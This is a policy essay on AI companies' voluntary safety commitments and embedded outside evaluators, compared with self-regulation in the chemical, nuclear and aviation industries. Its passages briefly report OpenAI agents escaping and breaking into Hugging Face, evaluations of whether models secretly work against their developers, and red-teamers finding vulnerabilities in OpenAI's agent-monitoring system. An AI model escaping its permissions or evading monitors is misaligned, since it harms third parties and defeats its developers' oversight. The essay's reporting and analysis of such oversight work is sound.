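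Anthropic explained that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. That may be right, because if several companies are about to build equally dangerous models, little is gained when only the most careful one stops. But a company can make the same argument about nearly any costly safety measure that its rivals have not adopted, and the more the measure costs, the more tempting the argument will be. Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly, which is better than breaking it in secret, but an official who was counting on it would have lost it either way.

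The new policy relies more on explanation. Anthropic now publishes risk reports and has invited outsiders to review them. METR (2026) examined the part of the February report on the risk of catastrophe if Claude models automated research and development. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and said it expected the company to change the public version. An official can learn more from such an exchange than from an assurance alone. But the old pledge would have required Anthropic to stop in some circumstances, and a critical review does not.

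### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release and reported how it performed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that embedded evaluators could also watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. They might discover whether a troubling incident was an isolated failure or part of a pattern.

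Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work.

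Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. The concern about secrets is reasonable, but the facts a company most wants to keep from competitors may be the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

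By 15 October Anthropic had agreed terms with METR that came close to Amodei's promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

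Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review.

Anthropic chose a business partner, the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant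 commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took longer and gave its evaluators less. In October it dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. Either way, the dismissals may have made remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

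On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of assessments. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out most of the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
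| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks | A single run; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

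The terms contain some real protections. OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something it cannot establish independently, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Even so, this is less than Altman had promised. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, thezvi points out, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose which staff members Apollo can speak to and must approve in advance the researchers, models and documents available to Transluce. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower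 than METR had proposed. Balesni recalled that during earlier negotiations over access, when Altman had already made the commitment in public, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

OpenAI instead presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under an accord with the White House, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under that accord, companies commit to independent assessments but not to employee-like access. The agreements may well satisfy the accord while falling short of Altman's pledge. Officials who hear that the company is meeting its commitments should ask which commitments it means.

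Better access would not solve every problem. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total, and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Longer visits would help, but a few evaluators may still struggle to read everything that thousands of agents produce.

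Both companies' cooperation had nevertheless produced some public results by early November. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new vulnerabilities. METR published that work on 22 October. It also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November.

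### The White House accord

The accord that OpenAI cited dates from 29 September 2026. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though the White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four points, under which each company is to:

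1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

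Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He also told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a route to self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

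The four points are more specific than most of the 2023 commitments. An outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor or set up a board committee. It is harder to judge whether the controls are "robust", and none of the points requires the company to publish what the auditor finds. The company also chooses the auditor, so one that wanted to do the minimum could pick a lenient auditor, keep the report private and truthfully say it had kept its promise.

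The four points also had no deadlines until the companies met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they planned to put the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

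In early December, most of the accord had not yet been carried out. OpenAI and Anthropic had outside evaluators at work or under contract, which at least partly meets the third point. The new dates suggest that at least some of the six companies still had to create a team or find an auditor. No deadline had passed yet, so no company had missed one. Within weeks, state officials will be able to check whether the companies met the first deadlines, but the officials are not parties to the accord and cannot enforce it.

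### What the promises produced

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to useful work that no law required at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine their models. Wang and colleagues credited only these two of the 16 companies with sharing non-public information with the government.

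These agreements led to at least one security fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the centre's experts tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. The experts at first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws. The account is OpenAI's own and is meant to show the partnership in a good light, but it describes a specific failure that competent outsiders found.

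Legislators also built on the companies' promises. The 2023 signatories had said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. By the time California passed its law for frontier developers in 2025, the main companies had already published safety frameworks, and the law made publication mandatory. In its findings, the legislature noted that major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The companies had shown that they could write such documents without great difficulty, which made it harder for them to argue that the requirement was unworkable.

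This is probably the best argument for voluntary commitments, but companies can use the same commitments to argue against legislation, as OpenAI did in its August 2025 letter to California.

### Whether the promises changed what the companies did

A company that keeps a commitment might have done the same thing without making it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published safety frameworks before they signed the Seoul commitments, so those commitments cannot explain why they published. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company that wants to sell a model has to tell customers what they can use it for.

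Companies also choose which promises to make. The seven that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 had an average score of 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The first group had slightly longer to publish its documents, but both had more than 15 months. The researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better. If so, an official can use the higher scores to identify companies that were already inclined to do these things, but not to measure the effect of signing.

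Suppose ten companies promise to publish a framework and eight do. If six would have published anyway, the promise changed the conduct of two. Researchers could estimate how many would have published anyway by looking at similar companies that made no promise, but there are few of these because nearly all the leading American developers signed the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies regularly report what they have done about each commitment, especially whether it changed their conduct. Such reports would help, though companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of their promises. Researchers studying older industries, such as chemicals, have had more time and better comparison groups.

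The timing of the Seoul frameworks is the strongest evidence that a promise changed what companies did. Five companies published their first frameworks in the month of the deadline, and xAI produced its draft that same month. It is unlikely that they were all about to publish anyway. The deadline probably affected when they published, and some might not have published at all without it.

OpenAI's reasons for admitting its four assessors are much harder to determine. Altman had promised to admit them, and the company had signed the accord. But state officials were also still applying the pressure that had preceded its pause in training, and that alone might have been enough to persuade the company.

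A company can also take precautions without having promised them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nine months later it delayed a training run to improve its safeguards. Competition, staff, investors and the fear of regulation all affect what a company does, whatever it has promised. An official deciding whether to accept a new commitment in place of a legal duty therefore needs to ask what the company would do without it. If the company would do the same thing anyway, she may still learn about its current practice from the commitment, but the commitment gives her little reason to expect that practice to continue once it becomes expensive.

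## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators made voluntary commitments decades before AI companies did, so researchers have had time to study the results. Comparing companies that joined a programme with companies that stayed out can mislead badly if the two groups differ in other ways. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger allowed for such differences when they studied Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry set up in 1989. They found that participants' plants did no better on average than the rest, and did worse by some measures. Without that adjustment, participants appeared to do much better, with toxic air pollution relative to plant size falling by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% a year among non-participants.

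### The selection problem

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, and those that join usually differ from the others beforehand. In the chemical industry, members tended to be bigger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than was normal for their size and line of business. Such differences can bias a comparison between the two groups in either direction. A heavy polluter may have cheap improvements still to make, so its pollution would have fallen quickly anyway, and the comparison overstates the programme's effect. The comparison understates the effect if the company joined because it was struggling to cut pollution and wanted help.

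Researchers can compare companies that are similar in size, sector and past record, but this controls only for differences that somebody has measured. A new chief executive who cares about safety may both join a programme and clean up the plants, and researchers have no data on how much she cares. Comparing each company before and after it joined controls for whatever stays constant about the company, but not for the effect of a new chief executive who arrived in the same year.

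A cleverer solution is to find an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes companies to join but has no other effect on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger based theirs on the other plants that a company owns. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care. When it joins, its plant in Louisiana joins too, although nobody was pressing for changes there. If pollution then falls faster at plants like the one in Louisiana than at similar plants outside the programme, the programme probably caused the difference.

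### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes of practice.

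*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no level of performance. A company could in principle satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

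King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with the norm for its size and sector that year.

King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by about 2. They suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and officials to the companies outside it. The programme may therefore have helped the environment in a way its designers did not intend.

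King and Lenox did not claim that Responsible Care made its members worse. When they compared each company with itself, the difference in improvement between members and other plants was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies. Still, none of the analyses showed that joining made a company improve faster.

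Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that participating in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

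The size of that estimate depends on the sample and the method. In an earlier version of the work, covering 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured pollution per employee and found no average effect in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in several others. Their method also assumes that pressure on one plant does not directly change pollution at another. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the extra pollution in Louisiana to Responsible Care. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme failed to reduce members' pollution than to conclude that the programme increased it.

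The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion can kill a company's own workers, wreck its equipment and make the news, which gives the company its own reasons to follow good advice about preventing one. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, and the harm is slow. If that is right, an AI company's promise to stop thieves from copying its models deserves more confidence than a promise to prevent harms that fall mainly on people outside it.

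From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from outside auditors. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and compared the change in accidents at members' sites with the change at other sites. They found no significant average effect. Accidents may have been too rare for the study to detect an improvement, or members may already have made the easy improvements. The auditors also certify a company's management system, and a company can have an orderly system and still have substantial risks.

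The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45% since 2017. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, as more facilities reported them. The sheet does not compare members with companies outside Responsible Care, so a regulator cannot tell from it how much the programme contributed to these changes.

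### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It measured both cuts from 1988, so reductions from before the programme counted towards the targets. Total emissions fell enough to meet both.

Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon studied chemical companies in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999) and concluded that the programme had caused significant reductions. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna disagreed in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007). *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) summarises their argument that the effect disappears once a researcher accounts for changes that affect every company from one year to the next, such as new laws or cheaper equipment.

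Suppose every company's emissions were falling by 10% a year, whether or not it had joined the programme, while membership was growing. A researcher who ignored the general trend would see lower emissions when membership was higher and credit the programme with a fall that was happening anyway. This was a real risk in studies of 33/50, because the law was already phasing out two of the programme's 17 chemicals to protect the ozone layer.

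Accounting for the trend could also hide a real benefit. If the publicity around 33/50 prompted companies outside the programme to clean up, their progress would count as part of the general trend, not as an effect of the programme. Researchers have not settled whether such programmes work in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a debate in which some authors find them quite effective while others argue "with equal conviction" that they are useless or worse.

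### When companies follow through

When an executive promises to do better, an attorney general would most like to know which companies keep such promises. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short have studied this question closely, using a policy that lets American companies report their own violations of environmental law.

Under its Audit Policy, the EPA can reduce or waive certain penalties for a company that discovers a violation, reports it promptly, corrects it and commits to policing itself in future. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes companies that set up internal compliance procedures and "promise never to do it again". The company must find the violation before the government or another outsider does. OpenAI could not have met that condition for the Hugging Face attack because, by its own account, it learned from the victim that its agents had escaped.

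Confessing to a violation is more informative than an assurance of good intentions, because the company gives the regulator evidence against itself. But it does not prove good faith, since a company could confess to a small violation to keep inspectors away from a big one. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, therefore examined how regulators treated companies that confessed and whether those companies deserved that treatment.

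To estimate what companies would have done without the programme, Toffel and Short matched facilities that reported their own violations with facilities that seemed equally likely to do so but did not, then compared how the two groups changed. Regulators shifted their attention away from the facilities that reported themselves. Toffel and Short conclude that this was warranted on average, because companies that reported violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their legal compliance and their environmental performance.

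A fall in violations alone would have been hard to interpret, because inspectors who visit a factory less often will find fewer violations there. Toffel and Short also measured environmental performance, which depends less on how often inspectors visit. In a version of the study they circulated in 2008, the measure was abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and these became less common at facilities that had promised to police themselves. Matching cannot rule out every other explanation. A factory that has just hired a conscientious environmental manager may disclose its old violations and run more cleanly afterwards, and the manager rather than the programme may be responsible for both.

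In the 2008 version, the improvement appeared strongly among facilities with clean compliance records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of it among facilities with more troubled histories, where regulators would most like the promise to work.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when a promise of self-regulation led to better compliance. Facilities kept their promises more often when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, as in the earlier work.

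Monitoring may help a company keep its promises because the company knows that somebody may notice if it stops trying. Managers who want to keep a promise can also tell their colleagues that an inspector might come, which strengthens their position in arguments about money. Monitoring competitors helps too, because a company that keeps an expensive promise is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals cannot quietly ignore theirs.

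The finding about threats is more surprising, and it has at least two plausible explanations. Under threat, managers may stop seeing the promise as their own duty and try to fulfil it as cheaply as possible. Threats may also change who makes promises. Companies that promise freely probably have some interest in the subject, but a threat also draws promises from companies that only want to avoid the penalty. If so, the threat doesn't affect sincere companies, but it makes the average promise less trustworthy.

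An attorney general should probably expect less from a commitment she obtained by threatening to sue, unless she can also monitor it. She still has reason to keep the power to sue. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, and a company may respond differently to a regulator who could punish it than to one who is already threatening to. Responsive regulation, which starts with persuasion and escalates later, depends on much the same distinction.

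In the two studies, regulators rewarded confession with less scrutiny, yet scrutiny made companies more likely to keep their promises. Companies that confessed improved on average even with fewer visits, so some relaxation was evidently safe. But if regulators stopped scrutinising companies once they confessed, they would remove one of the companies' reasons to follow through.

These results may not fully transfer to AI. The Clean Air Act has detailed rules, and a trained inspector can usually tell whether a factory is breaking them. Most duties on AI developers are new, so few companies have a compliance record long enough to classify as clean or troubled. Still, these findings are the most useful in this literature for a state official, because she can use them to decide what to do after accepting a promise. Short writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that watching companies is more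 effective than warning them.

### A promise signed by 181 chief executives

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 executives who signed it gave their personal assurance that they would serve customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal tested it in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* by comparing the signatories' companies with others in the same industries. The signatories' companies broke environmental and labour laws more often, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying.

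A regulator who had used the signature to pick out trustworthy companies would have been misled. This is roughly what the theory of cheap talk would predict, since signing required almost nothing of the executives. The comparison does not show that signing made any company behave worse. Large, prominent companies may attract more inspections, and a company in trouble over its treatment of workers has more reason to announce that it values them.

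Many of the executives who signed may not have committed their own companies. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), asked the signatories' companies who had approved signing. Of the 48 that replied, only one said that its board had. An attorney general can easily ask the same question of an AI executive who offers an assurance, to find out whether it binds anyone else at the company.

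### Why nuclear operators policed one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within months, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' shared risk that another serious accident at any plant might end public tolerance of them all.

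INPO sends teams to each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other operators. They watch people work, examine maintenance and training, and grade the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential but shares the grades among the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face other executives whose businesses that plant endangers. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance costs.

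Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harshly critical assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice revealed its own assessments to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

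Most observers consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a success, and unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the years after its creation. But every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all companies adopt a programme at the same time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which must account for some of the improvement.

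For years, INPO's reviews and the government's inspections both missed growing damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

### How the aviation regulator came to rely on Boeing

For decades the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let employees of aircraft manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf, because it could not hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft itself. Flying grew much safer during those decades. In 2009 the FAA gave Boeing authority to select and supervise the employees who did this work. Boeing had a strong reputation for engineering, and few companies knew more about building safe airliners.

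Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus, and developed it in a hurry. Its MCAS software could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on the reading of a single sensor. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA could not properly assess MCAS because it had received information about the system in fragments. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to force down two aircraft, killing 346 people.

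The House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020) cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, so it stood to lose a great deal of money if regulators looked closely at MCAS and required that training. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

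Most of Boeing's engineers probably cared about safety, and some raised concerns. But the FAA had come to rely on the company to tell it which changes were important, so it could not easily notice when the company stopped telling it. Even a deserved reputation for safety can do harm this way, because it gives a busy regulator a reason to look less closely just as the company's circumstances are changing.

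Both INPO and the Boeing arrangement relied on industry insiders. INPO's inspectors came mostly from other companies, which would suffer if the inspectors missed something, whereas Boeing's checkers had careers that depended on the company they were checking.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists what effective programmes have in common. They use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, they have impartial outsiders check compliance, and they give members somewhere to negotiate new rules as circumstances change. The cases above suggest some further conditions:

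| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Boeing's certification work | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect | No | Yes, including staff of other operators | The checkers worked for Boeing | At Anthropic and OpenAI, on negotiated terms |
| Somebody can impose a heavy penalty | Expulsion, never used | The regulator can shut a plant | The FAA could refuse approval | Courts, if a state sues and wins |
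| An accident at one company hurts its rivals | Yes | Yes, severely | Little, and Airbus could gain | To some extent |
| Competition is weak | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders can measure results | Yes, for emissions | Yes | Poorly, before the crashes | Poorly |

AI developers have made some progress on inspection. METR's access to Anthropic resembles an INPO visit in some ways, though OpenAI has given its assessors narrower assignments. But INPO's teams included people who ran reactors for a living. The equivalent would be Google's engineers inspecting OpenAI's training runs, which neither company would welcome because it would expose trade secrets. Nonprofit evaluators avoid this problem, but they are few and have less experience running such systems.

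AI developers are poorly placed to punish one another. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits the penalties an industry's members can impose for breaking a collective agreement, and AI companies that agreed to cut off a careless rival might face the same objection. The threat of punishment therefore has to come from someone else. States can fine and sue, but no American official can shut down a training run as quickly as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor.

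In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. The harm increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the industry created its self-regulatory body. However, members of Responsible Care did not cut their pollution any faster than non-members, so the programme may have protected companies from the consequences of each other's accidents more effectively than it protected the public from pollution.

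King and Lenox argue that fishermen who share a lake have to protect the fish because they suffer directly if they overfish it. Chemical companies instead shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think. Membership can also act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look careful, and it can help a company accused of negligence defend itself by saying it followed accepted practice. AI companies could use a joint accord in both ways.

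AI companies are somewhat exposed to each other's accidents. California's attorney general was looking closely at Anthropic as well as OpenAI after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a business that loses confidence in one AI company can buy from another, so an accident may bring a rival new customers as well as more scrutiny. Nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity to customers who had no other supplier, so they had little to gain from another operator's failure and could help it improve without losing much business. AI developers compete fiercely, so they are in roughly Boeing's position.

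In a theoretical model that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite, Dawson and Segerson showed that a critical number of companies may keep a voluntary programme going even while others exploit it, if those companies would suffer most from the stricter law that would follow its collapse. The largest AI developers could be in that position. But the model requires a credible prospect of stricter law. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, only a small subset of plants reduced their pollution because of Responsible Care, while a much larger subset increased it.

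The biggest difference between AI and the chemical industry may be the lack of measurement in AI. Researchers found Responsible Care's results disappointing, and they could show this only because a separate federal law required every large plant, whether or not its owner was a member, to report its emissions of the same chemicals every year. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers choose many of their own tests and thresholds, and they do not publish comparable annual counts of how often their agents exceed their permissions or staff override a safeguard. Until somebody requires such figures both from companies that make promises and from companies that do not, regulators will have no reliable way to tell whether the promises are working.

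## How OpenAI's assurances to California and Delaware became written conditions

Joining Responsible Care gave nobody the right to sue a chemical company. OpenAI was in a weaker position when it set out to restructure in 2024. Because it had begun as a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could sue to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI needed them to agree not to. By the time they agreed, in October 2025, OpenAI had put much of what it had assured them in writing.

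### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board kept full control of the subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's cap was 100 times its initial investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*.

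On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to replace this structure. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, but would have no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI explained that building AGI would take "far more resources than we'd initially imagined" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Investors were also pressing for a change. Mint reports that the $6.6 billion they invested in late 2024 would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company.

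The plan mattered for safety mainly because it would have changed the directors' duties. The nonprofit's directors had to put the mission first, even if the company never made a profit. The new company's directors would only have had to balance the mission against other interests, so a director who thought a model was dangerous could lawfully have weighed that danger against revenue.

### Why charity law gave two states a say

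A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors neglect its purpose, so a state's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Jennings as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California Attorney General Bonta's authority came from a state statute that also covers charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California, according to the memorandum the California Department of Justice (2025) later signed with OpenAI.

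Both officials supervised the company only through the charity that controlled it, so the December plan would have taken away most of their power over it. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, made this one of its main arguments in an open letter that April. Under the plan, only shareholders could have sued the directors over how they balanced profit and mission, and shareholders would mostly have wanted more profit.

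Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan got out but before OpenAI announced it. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help her judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. OpenAI's deadline strengthened the officials' position. According to Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*, the company reportedly had two years to restructure before much of the new money could become debt. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI expected to win could have taken most of that time.

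### OpenAI's letter of 15 May 2025

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits and labour groups petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring. On 5 May OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the change. OpenAI said its board made the decision after talks with civic leaders and both offices.

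Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) stated that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and that the company would need the nonprofit's consent to change its mission or sell itself.

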